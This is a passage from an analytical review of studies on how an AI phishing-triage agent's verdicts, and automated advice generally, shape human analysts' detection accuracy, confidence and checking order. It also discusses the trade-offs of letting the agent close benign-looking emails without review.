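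Studies of visual search suggest that the rarity of attacks among the surrounding emails could matter, because people miss rare targets more often than common ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of cases or fewer. The back part of the Aware queue had one attack in 20 emails, while one in five of the Control group's emails was an attack.

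The Aware group's results also fit the pattern seen when targets become rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, which covers research on X-rayed baggage, reports that people then find fewer targets, raise fewer false alarms and decide faster that nothing is there. The Aware group flagged 54% of the planted attacks in the back part of the queue, against 83% for Control, and wrongly flagged 14% of the correctly cleared legitimate emails, against 35%. They also spent less time on legitimate emails, though that difference was not statistically significant. Either explanation would predict the rise in c with almost no change in d′.

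Order may not explain everything. The laboratory comparisons often involve a larger change in how common targets are, such as 2% of cases instead of 50%, and a run of 20 emails gives people little time to get used to how rare targets are. A screener can also miss a weapon by never looking at the right part of the image, whereas an analyst has to open and judge each email.

It is also unclear whether people respond to how rare targets have been or to how rare they expect them to be. *Enhancing banknote authentication by guiding attention to security features* describes an experiment by Lau and Huang in which error rates followed the actual frequency of targets, not the frequency stated in the instructions, though participants may not have believed the instructions. Other research found that both matter. The Aware analysts were exposed to both influences, since they saw few attacks in the last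 20 emails and had read that 95% of the all-clears were correct.

Comparing the Blind group with the other two could separate the two explanations. Its analysts worked through the same sorted queue as the Aware group, but without seeing the verdicts or reasons. Any difference between Blind and Control would therefore come from the order, and any difference between Aware and Blind from the verdicts and reasons. Bono planned to compare the Aware group with both of the others, but the published breakdown by type of verdict covers only Aware and Control. He used the Blind group to explain the gain in productivity, measured as attacks found per minute of analyst time. Depending on the scenario, removing the emails with an all-clear from the queue accounted for 78% to 87% of that gain, and seeing the verdicts and reasons accounted for the rest. Those shares don't explain why analysts missed the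 planted attacks.

If the order caused most of the misses, an organisation could reduce them by shuffling the queue and still show the verdicts. If the verdicts caused most of them, shuffling would achieve little, and hiding each verdict until the analyst had answered would help more.

### Closing emails without human review

Bono instead argues that because analysts mostly agree with an all-clear, asking them to check those emails takes time and adds little protection. He recommends that the agent close those emails itself and that analysts see only the alarms. Bono calls this the "resolve-benign" protocol, and the product already works this way. To estimate its effect, he combined the Aware group's answers on the alarms with the agent's own verdicts on everything else.

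The saving is large. Microsoft puts the share of reported emails that turn out to be harmless at more than 90% in most organisations. On Bono's original emails, where the agent made no mistakes, analysts under this rule found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as the Control group. With 20% of emails malicious and the agent's precision and recall both at 80%, they still found about three times as many. (Precision is the share of emails flagged as malicious that really are, and recall is the share of malicious emails that get flagged.)

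Under the rule, analysts lose the chance to catch a miss during normal work. With 80% recall, the agent flags 80 of every 100 attacks, and analysts confirm about 70 of those. The agent closes the other 20. Based on the trial, analysts who reviewed those 20 with the verdict in view would have caught 54% of them, or about 11. This review would raise the number of attacks caught from about 70 to 81, though Bono describes its benefit as minimal.

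The review would also take a lot of time. If 12% of 1,000 reported emails were malicious, as in Bono's original sample, an agent with 80% precision and recall would issue 880 all-clears, 24 of them wrong. Aware analysts spent about 1.8 minutes on each legitimate email, so checking all 880 would take roughly 26 hours and catch about 13 attacks, or one for every two hours of work. (Bono's table gives the times in seconds, but he must mean minutes, because nobody could open and read the files in two seconds.) The analysts would also wrongly flag about 120 legitimate emails. Two hours of work per attack is easy to justify if the attack would have emptied a company account, but much harder if it was a clumsy scam.

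Bono also concludes that closing these emails does not reduce protection, but his data are too imprecise to support that. With the agent at 80% recall, the Aware group and the agent together caught 70% of attacks, while the Control group caught 79%. Adjusted for the analysts' experience, the estimated loss was 4 percentage points (p = 0.497), which implies a range from a loss of about 16 points to a gain of about 8. That range is too wide to show whether recall stayed within about 3 points of manual work, which was one of the trial's stated questions.

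Analysts can still recover a closed email if they decide to look for it. According to Microsoft's documentation, they can filter the queue for incidents the agent has handled, open one and change its classification. The agent can also learn from analysts' corrections, once a person approves each one for that purpose. Analysts who see mainly alarms will mainly correct false alarms, so their feedback could lead the agent to give more all-clears while its misses go uncorrected.

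Bono compares closing the emails with reviewing them while the verdict is visible, but does not consider reviewing them with the verdict hidden. Control analysts, who saw no verdict, missed only 17% of the planted attacks. They also wrongly flagged about a third of legitimate emails, so reviewing the whole queue this way would bring back most of the work that the agent saves. Reviewing a random sample would take less work. If an organisation mixed a few dozen closed emails into the ordinary queue each week, without their verdicts, it could estimate how many attacks the agent was missing and would catch some of them.

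### Stated and experienced reliability

The Aware analysts learned the agent's accuracy from a sentence in the instructions. Someone who uses a tool for months can instead learn its accuracy by finding out which verdicts were right. *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) gave reasons to expect different results from these two ways of learning. People's impression of a tool's reliability usually differs from the true figure, and decision-making research has repeatedly found that people choose differently when they read a probability than when they learn it from outcomes.

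Chen, Proctor and Li (2016), in *Human Trust in Automation in a Phishing Context*, described an experiment in which participants judged emails with the help of an automated phishing detector. The researchers varied the detector's reliability, whether participants knew how reliable it was, and whether they received feedback on their choices. They also varied whether the detector tended towards misses or false alarms, and how difficult the emails were, because a pilot study had suggested that both might be critical. They asked participants how much they trusted the detector and separately recorded whether participants followed its warnings, since stated trust may not match behaviour.

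*The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust* (Chen, Mishler and colleagues, 2018) reported two further experiments. The detector's reliability strongly affected people's performance, although the benefit of a more reliable detector may have depended on how hard the emails were to judge. Feedback brought both the trust people reported and the trust they showed in their behaviour closer to the detector's actual reliability. Stating the reliability raised only reported trust. *Automation Error Type and Methods of Communicating Automation Reliability Affect Trust* (Chen, Mishler and Hu, 2021) concluded that the type of error also affects trust and performance.

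These findings cast doubt on Bono's use of a stated accuracy figure as a substitute for familiarity with the agent. The procedure he describes includes no feedback, so the Aware group had no chance to discover that one of the all-clears was wrong. The trial therefore measures how people respond to an agent that is new to them. An analyst who had followed the agent's advice and approved a real attack, then found out, might treat the next all-clear differently.

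In ordinary work, people learn about a tool's false alarms much faster than about its false all-clears. A false alarm tends to come to light because an analyst investigates it and finds nothing, or because a customer asks why nobody answered their email. A false all-clear may stay hidden until someone traces a stolen password back to the email, if anyone ever does. If the tool closes emails by itself, people may never learn about its false all-clears.

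False alarms can do delayed harm that a single session can't measure. Walton College's *Phishing for Billions When Accuracy Isn't Enough* summarises two studies of anti-phishing tools by Steelman, Schuetz and Syler. People relied more on accurate tools, and frequent warnings increased their trust in a tool if the warnings were right. If a tool often flagged messages wrongly, people became very sceptical of it. One false alarm barely affected Bono's analysts, but after 50 an analyst may start to dismiss correct alarms too, which could help an attack succeed.

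Knowing that a tool misses things can make people worse at their other work. *Error Type, Risk, Performance, and Trust* (Zhao, 2019) discusses two driving studies in which misses and false alarms both reduced performance, but misses did more damage to a second task unrelated to driving. This was probably because drivers who could not count on a warning had to keep watching the road themselves. An analyst who knew that the agent missed attacks would similarly have to go back to reading everything, which would protect the organisation but use up the time the agent was meant to save.

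### Why an alarm starts a search and an all-clear ends it

One plausible explanation for the asymmetry is that an analyst who sees an alarm goes looking for the problem, while one who sees an all-clear has less reason to keep looking because it implies there is nothing to find. Models of when people stop searching make this idea more precise.

Two sample justifications in Bono's paper show how this could happen. In an alarm, the agent pointed to a fake DocuSign notification and a link that redirected to a domain that did not belong to the company. An analyst can check that claim against the list of links and the image of the linked page. In an all-clear, the agent reported that it found no evidence of phishing, fraud or malware, and that the sender's domain, branding and unsubscribe options were consistent with a newsletter. It also mentioned that the sender was new and the domain's reputation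 unknown, but dismissed both points. An analyst could not disprove a justification like this by looking up a single fact. They would have to search the whole email for something the agent had overlooked, and the all-clear seemed to make that search unnecessary.

The time analysts spent is consistent with this account. The Aware group spent an average of 2.8 minutes on each malicious email, against 1.9 for Control (p = 0.006), and 1.8 minutes on each legitimate one, against 2.4 (p = 0.126). But the sorted queue complicates these figures too, because it put four of the five attacks at the start for the Aware group, when people were still learning where to find the files and would probably have been slow on any email. The averages also group emails by what they really were, not by the agent's verdict, so the time for malicious emails includes the planted false all-clear.

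If the alarms did prompt analysts to search longer, this did not make them much more accurate. They rejected 46% of the false alarms, while Control analysts, who saw no verdict, did slightly better and judged 52% of the same emails legitimate. The extra checking may have roughly cancelled out the alarm's influence.

Ordinary email users may respond differently from Bono's analysts. Investigating alarms is an analyst's job, and in this trial a confirmed attack earned four times as many points as a legitimate email. An employee who sees a red warning on an invoice can delete the invoice and has little reason to check whether the warning was right. An alarm can stop an employee from checking, just as an all-clear can, so a false alarm might change more decisions than it did among the analysts.

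## What a wrong report does to confidence

In most of the experiments described so far, people had to choose between "phishing" and "legitimate". At work, they can usually also leave the message alone until somebody else has looked at it. Pilavakis and colleagues analysed help-desk tickets from people who had asked for that kind of help.

How sure people feel helps determine whether they click, report the message or ask someone. Suppose an accountant thinks an invoice is genuine but is only 55% sure. She may phone the supplier before paying. If a report wrongly says the invoice is safe and makes her 95% sure, she pays without phoning. She judged the invoice genuine both times, so an experiment that scored only that judgement would show no effect from the report.

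Someone with no doubts about an email has little reason to check it, but doubt doesn't always lead to a safe decision. *Why People Still Fall for Phishing Emails* (2024), an investigation of how people decide what to do with an email, found that people used unsafe methods to check messages they doubted. Mistaken ideas about what attackers can do could also lead people to respond unsafely to an email they suspected.

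### Calibration and resolution

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. Perfectly calibrated people are right about 80% of the emails on which they say they are 80% sure, and the same holds at every other level of confidence. Resolution is how much a person's accuracy differs between confident and less confident answers.

Both come from the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a person's confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The score splits into three parts:

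Brier score = calibration − resolution + o(1 − o)

Calibration = (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − oₖ)²

Resolution = (1/N) Σ nₖ(oₖ − o)²

N is the number of judgements and o is the share that were right. To calculate the other terms, researchers sort the judgements into bands of confidence, such as 50–59% and 60–69%. Band k contains nₖ judgements, their average confidence is fₖ, and the share that were right is oₖ. A calibration score of 0 is perfect. A resolution score of 0 means that accuracy was the same in every band, so confidence did not help to predict which judgements were right.

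For example, Ana and Ben each judge 40 emails and get 30 right. Ana says she is 75% sure every time. Her calibration is perfect, but her resolution is 0 because she is equally sure of her right and wrong answers, so nobody could use her confidence to pick out the ten emails to check again. Ben says he is 95% sure of the 30 he gets right and 85% sure of the ten he gets wrong. His calibration is poor (0.18) because he is far too sure of his mistakes, but his resolution (0.19) is as high as it can be with 30 right answers out of 40. If Ben forwarded every email on which he was less than 90% sure, a colleague would receive exactly the ten he got wrong.

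The resolution formula ignores the direction of the difference, so someone who was usually right when unsure and usually wrong when sure could also score highly. Researchers therefore often also compare average confidence on right answers with average confidence on wrong ones.

### Confidence without a report

In *Better beware*, Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis (2019) measured both properties in 250 people who judged emails without a report. After reading a short cartoon about phishing, each person took the role of an office worker and looked at 19 phishing and 19 legitimate emails. They rated their confidence in each answer from 50% (a guess) to 100%.

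| | All emails | Legitimate | Phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 85% | 85% | 86% |
| Accuracy | 67% | 76% | 58% |
| Confidence minus accuracy (points) | 18 | 9 | 28 |
| Calibration (0 is perfect) | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

Canfield and her co-authors concluded that people had reasonable calibration but poor resolution. "Reasonable" seems generous, because the formula squares each gap between confidence and accuracy, so a person whose confidence was 28 points too high in every band would also score about 0.08. Some of the measured error is probably noise, since 38 judgements divided among six bands leave only about six in each, but the 18-point gap between average confidence and accuracy does not depend on the bands.

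Participants' average resolution score was only 0.03, out of a maximum of about 0.22 at 67% accuracy, and even that may be due to chance. Accuracy varies randomly between small confidence bands, so by a rough calculation, someone who used all six bands and whose confidence was unrelated to their accuracy would still score about 0.03. Splitting the emails into phishing and legitimate makes the bands smaller and the chance variation larger, so the slightly higher scores in the last two columns are weak evidence that confidence tracked accuracy.

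In the pooled answers, when people said they were 90–99% sure, they were right 70% of the time overall and only 56% of the time on phishing emails. The share of people who recognised a phishing email ranged from 15% to 85% depending on the email, yet average confidence stayed between about 80% and 90% for every one.

The NEST-Phish participants did better, with confidence about 10 points higher when they were right than when they were wrong. Winokur and colleagues found no significant difference in that gap between phishing and legitimate emails. The ratings for right and wrong answers still overlapped a lot. If they followed bell curves, a randomly chosen correct answer would have a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 62% of the time. Participants' average confidence was about 78 out of 100, slightly below their accuracy. That doesn't necessarily make them more modest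 than Canfield's participants, because the NEST-Phish scale started at 0, while Canfield's started at 50.

Poor resolution may matter outside the laboratory too. Canfield and colleagues had data from software that monitored the home computers of 93 of the participants. Participants with better resolution were somewhat less likely to have malicious files on their computers (a correlation of −0.27). But only nine of the 93 had no malicious files, so this is weak evidence.

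So a wrong report reaches people who are already overconfident, especially about attacks, and whose doubts are a poor guide to their mistakes.

### Higher confidence in wrong answers

The strongest evidence that wrong advice can raise confidence while lowering accuracy comes from questions about films. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Everyone got the same six questions about visual details, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some also received advice from an AI model.

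The researchers wanted the advice to be wrong, so they chose questions about details that people rarely write about online. They used Step 3.5 Flash because it almost always got these details wrong and was easy to build into the survey. Stronger models often answered the same questions correctly, although GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed on the hardest one, about a character's car. The experiments therefore show how people respond to wrong answers, but provide little evidence of how often AI gives them.

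The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that, with AI available, accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, confidence rose from 30% to 76%, and "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%. Confidence therefore exceeded accuracy by 3 percentage points without AI and by 67 with it.

The fall from 44% to 3% comes from an experiment with 310 people, and the accuracy figures are averages over several experiments. Only one experiment, with 812 people, measured confidence, and it showed nearly the same gaps. It also tested whether money made people more careful, by paying half of them 10 cents for each right answer, deducting 10 cents for each wrong one, and deducting nothing if they declined to answer.

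| Experiment that measured confidence | No AI, no money at stake | AI, no money at stake | No AI, money at stake | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence (0–100) | 29.6 | 75.9 | 37.7 | 73.5 |
| Correct answers | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Confidence minus accuracy (points) | about 2 | about 66 | about 5 | about 57 |
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |

Even without AI, people declined to answer less often in this experiment than in the earlier ones, possibly because being asked to rate their confidence encouraged them to guess.

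The AI's advice made people miss questions they would have got right, as well as filling blanks with wrong guesses. Without money at stake, people got 28 of every 100 questions right on their own and 10 with the AI. They therefore lost at least 18 of those 28 correct answers, or about 64%, because of the advice. That is fairly close to the 75% of people who gave up a correct answer after the planted all-clear in the SmishX study, although the tasks have little in common.

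Marcoccia and her co-authors argue that sensible reliance on a good tool can't explain this, because the tool was bad. But the participants didn't know that, and 76% confidence might be about right for the questions people normally ask. The experiment shows that confidence can be badly wrong when a tool fails on an unusual set of questions. It's less clear that the participants reasoned badly. The correct answers they abandoned are better evidence of bad reasoning, since at least some of those participants presumably remembered something that contradicted the advice.

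Shaw and Nave partly address this objection in related experiments that secretly varied the AI's accuracy. Marcoccia and colleagues report that people in those experiments also became less accurate and more confident when they consulted an AI that was wrong, and that neither payment nor time pressure removed the effect. According to The Next Web, participants accepted wrong answers about 80% of the time. No one has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right.

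### What money changed

Under the payment rule, answering a question was worthwhile only if the chance of being right was above 50%. People with the AI were 73.5% confident on average, so by their own estimate they should have answered. They were right 17% of the time and declined to answer 2% of the time, which works out to an average loss of about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with about 8 cents for people without the AI. False confidence cost the people with the AI money because it stopped them from declining, which was free.

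Payment made people more careful about the AI's advice. They asked for it on an average of 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4. Their accuracy with AI available rose from 10% to 17%, but their confidence hardly changed. Without AI, payment raised confidence by 8 points and accuracy by about 6.

In the next experiment, 843 people were reminded of the payment rule at every question and were not asked about their confidence. This time payment increased "I don't know" answers from 2% to 8% with AI available, and from 32% to 41% without it. Accuracy with AI rose from 11% to 16%. The researchers had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on people's willingness to say "I don't know", but they found no clear evidence of this in any of the three experiments that tested it. Payment and AI seemed to have separate effects, and the effect of AI was much larger.

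In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically beside each question, as an automated report often appears beside an email. People declined 1% of the time with the advice and 35% without it. With money at stake, the figures were 7% and 39%. So the effect doesn't depend on people choosing to ask the AI. This experiment didn't measure confidence either.

Small payments only roughly represent the cost of a phishing attack. An employee who could lose their job over a bad transfer has more reason to be careful than someone who could lose 10 cents. But that employee reads dozens of ordinary emails a day and gets no reminder of the stakes before each one.

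### How far the film results apply to phishing

People should find some wrong reports easier to doubt when they are judging an email than when they are remembering a film. Someone who has forgotten the colour of a uniform in the film has nothing to check the AI's answer against, but an email reader can look at the sender's address, the link and the request, and may know whether they were expecting the message.

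People also start out more confident when judging phishing than they did in the film experiment. Participants in that experiment were about 30% confident without AI, which left plenty of room for an increase. Canfield's participants started at 85%, so a report could have raised their average by no more than 15 points. In phishing, much of the damage could come from people staying just as confident when a wrong report makes them less accurate. If the SmishX participants had been 85% confident both before and after they read the planted all-clear, the drop in accuracy from 48% to about 12% would have widened the gap between confidence and accuracy from 37 to about 73 points.

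### Confidence in a decision, in oneself and in the tool

The relevant phishing studies measure different kinds of confidence. A person can be confident in a single decision, in their general ability to spot phishing, or in the tool, which researchers usually call trust. These can vary independently. Someone who thinks they are bad at spotting phishing but trusts the software may be very sure that a particular email is safe because the software labelled it safe.

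Morales Flores and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence in their ability to identify spam before and after judging the four emails. The ratings did not change significantly in the group with the chatbot (p = 0.219) or in the group without it (p = 0.291). Afterwards, 83.6% of the chatbot group and 83.2% of the other group said they were confident in their ability.

Trust differed much more. In the chatbot group, 86.4% trusted the chatbot to give accurate and reliable answers, compared with 54.8% of the group that worked without it, who had not tried the tool in the study. Chatbot users were no more accurate, but they were about twice as likely to say they had learned something new about detecting spam emails (37.3% against 19.2%).

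This study does not contradict the film experiments. The researchers asked people whether they were good at identifying spam, and people could easily have given the same answer as before while becoming much more certain about an email the chatbot had just assessed. The study also can't show how an error affects confidence, because the live chatbot may not have repeated its earlier mistakes.

*PiMRef* (2025) tested explanations from a phishing detector in a user study. Participants rated their general ability at the start and then their confidence in each judgement. They could answer "phishing", "benign" or "unsure", and the researchers scored "unsure" as incorrect. This is a fair way to measure detection, but it gives the same score to someone who would have asked for help and someone who would have clicked. If a wrong report changed a person's answer on a phishing email from "unsure" to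 a confident "benign", their score would stay the same.

Saka and colleagues came closer to the right test because they measured both confidence and accuracy in their experiment with inaccurate advice, but their abstract gives no result for confidence.

### Lower confidence on wrong decisions

Stavrakas, Crichigno and Hikmet report a more encouraging result in *A Defensive Mirroring Framework for Explainable Detection of AI-Enabled Spear Phishing*. Their system collects public information about an email's links, domains and other technical details, looks for manipulation tactics, and uses an LLM to write a verdict with a short explanation. They divided 207 people into three groups and asked them to judge real emails from a large university. One group had no help, another saw the technical findings, and the third saw the verdict and explanation.

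Accuracy was about 51% without help, 77% with the technical findings and 98% with the full report, which included the verdict and explanation. Confidence also rose with each level of help. In all three groups people were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, and Stavrakas and colleagues say confidence was still "meaningfully lower" on the few wrong decisions made with the full report. They conclude that the report improved calibration and did not cause overconfidence.

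Lower confidence on wrong answers is evidence of resolution, meaning that people's confidence helps separate their right answers from their wrong ones. Showing good calibration would require comparing the level of confidence with accuracy, and the paper gives no confidence figures. People with the full report could have been 90% sure when they were wrong and 97% sure when they were right, and the paper's description of their confidence would still be accurate.

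The experiment also had no planted errors. People without help did no better than guessing, so those with the report could hardly have reached 98% unless its verdicts were nearly always right. Many of their few mistakes may therefore have come from rejecting a correct verdict. Disagreement of this kind normally lowers confidence, as Marcoccia and colleagues note from earlier research on conflicting evidence. But when a person follows a false all-clear, the report supports their wrong answer, so their confidence could be just as high as when the report is right.

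If so, a report that is usually correct could make employees' confidence a better guide to their accuracy on most emails, but a worse one on the emails the report gets wrong. That would be a problem for an organisation that tells employees to ask the help desk whenever they are unsure. Employees who disagreed with a correct report would ask, and the help desk would correct them, but employees who believed a false all-clear would feel sure and wouldn't ask.

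To test this, researchers would have to plant errors in the reports, record people's confidence in every decision, and compare those who followed a wrong report with those who followed a right one. If both groups were equally confident, the help desk could not rely on employees' doubts to catch the software's mistakes.

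## The order in which people examine the report and the email

An automated report can appear above an email, beside it, or only after the reader has given an answer. The order matters if people stop looking once they feel sure, because someone who first reads a report that wrongly calls the email safe may never check the sender's address or the link. How much checking the report prevents depends on what people would have checked without it.

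### What people check without a report

*Eyes on the Phish(er)* (Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues, 2024) recorded where people looked as they worked through an inbox. The 115 participants, all students or staff at a university, played temporary office workers helping with a club's event. They had 15 minutes to deal with 20 or 30 emails, four of which were phishing, and the researchers did not mention phishing beforehand. On average, participants fell for 2.7 of the four, by submitting their details to a fake website or clicking on a malicious attachment.

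The eye tracker produced usable data for 78 people. Those who looked at the sender's name and address for at least two seconds in more of the phishing emails tended to fall for fewer of them (correlation of −0.36). Only two participants checked where a phishing link led by holding the mouse over it and reading the address, and both reported the email. Most people first saw the real address in their browser after clicking, and those who looked at it there were no less likely to submit their details.

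Zhuo and colleagues conclude that attention to the sender can protect people. The correlation is consistent with that, but it would also appear if people who were already suspicious looked at the sender to confirm their suspicion. People who looked at the button or text covering a link were more likely to be caught, but this correlation could also arise because people have to look at a button to click it.

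*Forest or trees?* (Conway, Yu and colleagues, 2025) recorded the order in which people checked the parts of an email, and its results suggest the opposite. Every part was blurred, and 87 participants clicked on one part at a time to read it. On phishing emails, they were right 65% of the time when they opened the sender's address first and 87% of the time when they did not. They were right 75% of the time when they opened the address at any point, and 97% when they never did.

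Reading the address is unlikely to have made people worse at detecting phishing. Some phishing emails were probably obvious from the text alone, and people checked the address when they were unsure. That explains the second comparison better than the first, since someone who opens the address first hasn't read anything else yet. But when Conway and colleagues compared people instead of individual judgements, neither checking the sender nor checking it first predicted how many phishing emails a person caught. Their participants also knew they were looking for phishing, unlike Zhuo's.

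People who read a cue may still misinterpret it. In *Checking, nudging or scoring?* (Zheng and Becker, 2023), 27 university staff talked aloud while they dealt with a simulated inbox. They mostly read the same details but drew different conclusions from them. For instance, they disagreed about whether work email from a free provider was suspicious.

Many readers may click before they interpret the address. One of the phishing emails in the eye-tracking study copied a Google Docs sharing notice, and the 56 people who clicked its link and gave up their password had read it for an average of only 2.5 seconds before clicking. When participants later explained why they had fallen for phishing emails, they said 94 times that they had trusted the sender, but they had spent more than two seconds on the sender's details in only ten of those cases. Yet they could usually find a warning sign when they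 looked for one. After the researchers revealed which emails were phishing and asked participants to circle anything suspicious, they found something in all but 25 of 408 cases.

*Surface vs semantic feature priority in phishing email judgments* (Bohil, 2026) examined whether people respond more to an email's appearance or to its meaning. Fifty-eight people rated how noticeable five features were in each of 50 emails, and how authentic and dangerous each email seemed. Two were surface features, an abnormal structure and links urging action. The other three concerned meaning, such as whether the story was plausible. A model that used only the two surface features gave the simplest adequate account of the ratings. When predicting whether a rating was low, medium or high, it was correct 65% of the time for authenticity and 60% of the time for danger.

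These ratings do not show what people looked at or in what order, and being asked to rate five features may have made people notice some they would normally ignore. But if readers do judge mainly by appearance, they have little reason to examine a well-formatted attack further, even before a report labels it safe.

### How a chatbot changed the reasons people gave

Morales Flores and colleagues asked participants to explain each answer, then counted the cues they mentioned. On the Netflix phishing email, people who worked alone mostly cited the sender and the link, while people with the chatbot were more likely to cite the content.

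| Cue mentioned | Netflix, no chatbot | Netflix, with chatbot | Work-from-home scam, no chatbot | Work-from-home scam, with chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | 90% | 45% | 19% | 5% |
| Link | 76% | 32% | 17% | 19% |
| Content, such as tone or urgency | 20% | 63% | 96% | 94% |
| Request for personal information | 12% | 39% | 3% | 17% |

The researchers report a significant difference only for the Netflix email, but their percentages for the scam suggest one there too. A simple comparison of proportions gives a p-value below 0.001 for both the fall in mentions of the sender and the rise in mentions of the request. The chatbot seems to have shifted people's explanations in a similar direction on both emails.

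One possible reason is that participants pasted only the body of the email into the chat. The chatbot could then have discussed the wording and the request, but might not have had the sender's address or the link's real destination. Participants may also have repeated the chatbot's reasons without changing what they looked at. One participant had evidently checked the sender before asking, because they thanked the chatbot for confirming what they already thought from the odd spacing and the email address. We can't tell from the stated reasons how many others did the same.

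The model had labelled the Netflix email correctly before the study, so a wrong report didn't cause the shift on that email either. The same shift could do harm if an attack had harmless wording and people could recognise it only by the sender or the link.

### A reader who stops early

A calculation shows how the order could change a decision even if people weigh every cue correctly. If one message in five in a queue is an attack, the odds that an email from it is phishing are 1 to 4 before anyone reads it. Suppose the sender's address does not match the company named in the email, a mismatch that is eight times as common in attacks as in legitimate mail. The link does not match either, which is six times as common in attacks. The report gives an all-clear. The software clears 95% of legitimate emails and 5% of attacks, so an all-clear is 19 times as common for legitimate mail.

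These numbers are invented, but the method is standard. Each piece of evidence multiplies or divides the odds:

(1/4) × 8 × 6 ÷ 19 = 12/19 ≈ 0.63

Odds of 0.63 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 39%. The order of multiplication doesn't affect the result, so a reader who considers all the evidence arrives at about 39% whether they start with the report or the email.

Now suppose the reader stops as soon as they feel sure. They answer "legitimate" if the probability of phishing falls below 2%, and "phishing" if it rises above 90%.

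| Order of reading | After the first item | After the second | After the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report, then sender and link in either order | 1.3% (stops) | – | – |
| Sender, link, report | 67% | 92% (stops) | – |
| Link, sender, report | 60% | 92% (stops) | – |
| Sender, report, link | 67% | 9.5% | 39% |
| Link, report, sender | 60% | 7.3% | 39% |

Two readers who follow the same rule can reach opposite answers about the same email and report, depending on what they examine first. A reader who opens the report first stops at a 1.3% probability of phishing and accepts the email without seeing either mismatch. A reader who checks the sender and the link first stops at 92% and rejects the email without seeing the report's all-clear. A reader who opens the report between checking the sender and the link examines all three and remains unsure.

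If the email is an attack, the person who started with the email is right. But that person is more confident than the full evidence justifies, because 61 of every 100 emails with two mismatches and an all-clear would be legitimate. Starting with the email protects people against false all-clears, but it also leads them to reject some legitimate mail that the software had correctly cleared.

Stopping after the report isn't careless either. Of 1,000 emails in this queue, 200 are attacks, and the software clears ten of those along with 760 legitimate emails. Someone who accepts every all-clear judges 98.7% of the cleared emails correctly. The rest are the ten attacks, which they miss even when the sender's address would have made the attack obvious.

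The result depends on where the reader starts and stops. If the lower limit were 1% instead of 2%, the person who opened the report first would continue and reach 39%. With the 2% limit, an all-clear ends the search only if it divides the odds by more than about 12, so a more accurate tool is more likely to stop people from looking further.

Whether the reader stops checking also depends on the share of messages that are attacks. In many experiments half the messages are phishing, and the same all-clear would then leave the probability of phishing at 5%, which is too high for this reader to stop. Such experiments could therefore underestimate how often an all-clear ends the search at work. In an ordinary inbox where fewer than 2% of messages are attacks, the probability would be below the reader's limit before any checking, which may be why people click after a couple of seconds. The example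 fits better when something has already made the reader suspicious, or when the email is in a queue of reported messages.

The calculation also treats the three pieces of evidence as independent. Real software often bases its verdict on the same sender and link that the reader checks, so multiplying all three may count some of the evidence twice. The true probability could be above or below 39%.

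### Early stopping and anchoring

Order can also matter because of anchoring, which means giving too much weight to the first piece of information. Unlike a reader who stops early, an anchored reader sees the later evidence but changes their judgement too little in response.

In the example, suppose that a reader looks at everything but gives whatever comes after the first source only half its proper weight, which in the calculation means taking the square root of each multiplier. This reader ends at about 8% if they start with the report, but at about 73% if they start with the sender and link and give only the report half weight. Anchoring and early stopping therefore push the answer in the same direction, so they would be hard to distinguish in an experiment that recorded only the answers.

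Eye tracking could help show whether people stop early after a false all-clear or are anchored by it. If they stop early, they should spend little or no time on the sender and the link. If they are anchored, they should look at both and still answer "legitimate". In 12 cases, Zhuo's participants did something similar to the latter without any report. They rated a phishing email as trustworthy while writing that they did not trust its sender.

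*Stuck on Suggestions* measured how far AI advice pulled the estimates of 28 pathology experts. They looked at 20 images of tissue and estimated what percentage of the cells were tumour cells, first alone and then, two weeks later, with the AI's estimate on the screen. A common measure of this pull is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

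If a pathologist first says 20%, the AI says 40% and the pathologist's final answer is 30%, the weight given to the AI's advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The experts' average weight was 0.51, calculated with a version of the formula that keeps the result between 0 and 1. It rose from 0.48 to 0.54 when they had only ten seconds per image.

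Moving halfway towards advice, which the paper calls a moderate anchoring effect, can be sensible. If an adviser is about as accurate as you are and makes different mistakes, the average of the two estimates will usually be more accurate than either one. Better evidence of a problem is that the experts still moved towards the AI's estimates when its advice was poor, although less strongly. We can't tell from the study whether order mattered, because in the second round the experts always had the image and the AI's estimate together.

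The distinction affects what a designer should change. People who stop early need a reason to look at the sender and the link, while people anchored by the report will look at them anyway and may instead need to form an opinion before it appears.

### Judging the message before seeing the report

Asking people to answer before they see the report might help with both problems, because they have to rely on the email until then. A literature search found no completed experiment that compared report-first and email-first judgements of phishing. The website of a study called *PhishGuard* describes a design that could make this comparison. People classify 15 emails, and they see an AI prediction before deciding in one mode and after deciding in another. The closest results come from other tasks.

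Two experiments in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) had people judge defendants in criminal cases with support from a supposed AI system. Participants received the support either before or after making their own judgement. Wrong support affected their judgements, particularly when it came first. This result favours judging before seeing the advice.

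*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with a less encouraging result. Participants saw pairs of photographs and judged whether both were of the same person. The AI was right on 92.5% of the pairs. Participants knew that it could be wrong, but not how often.

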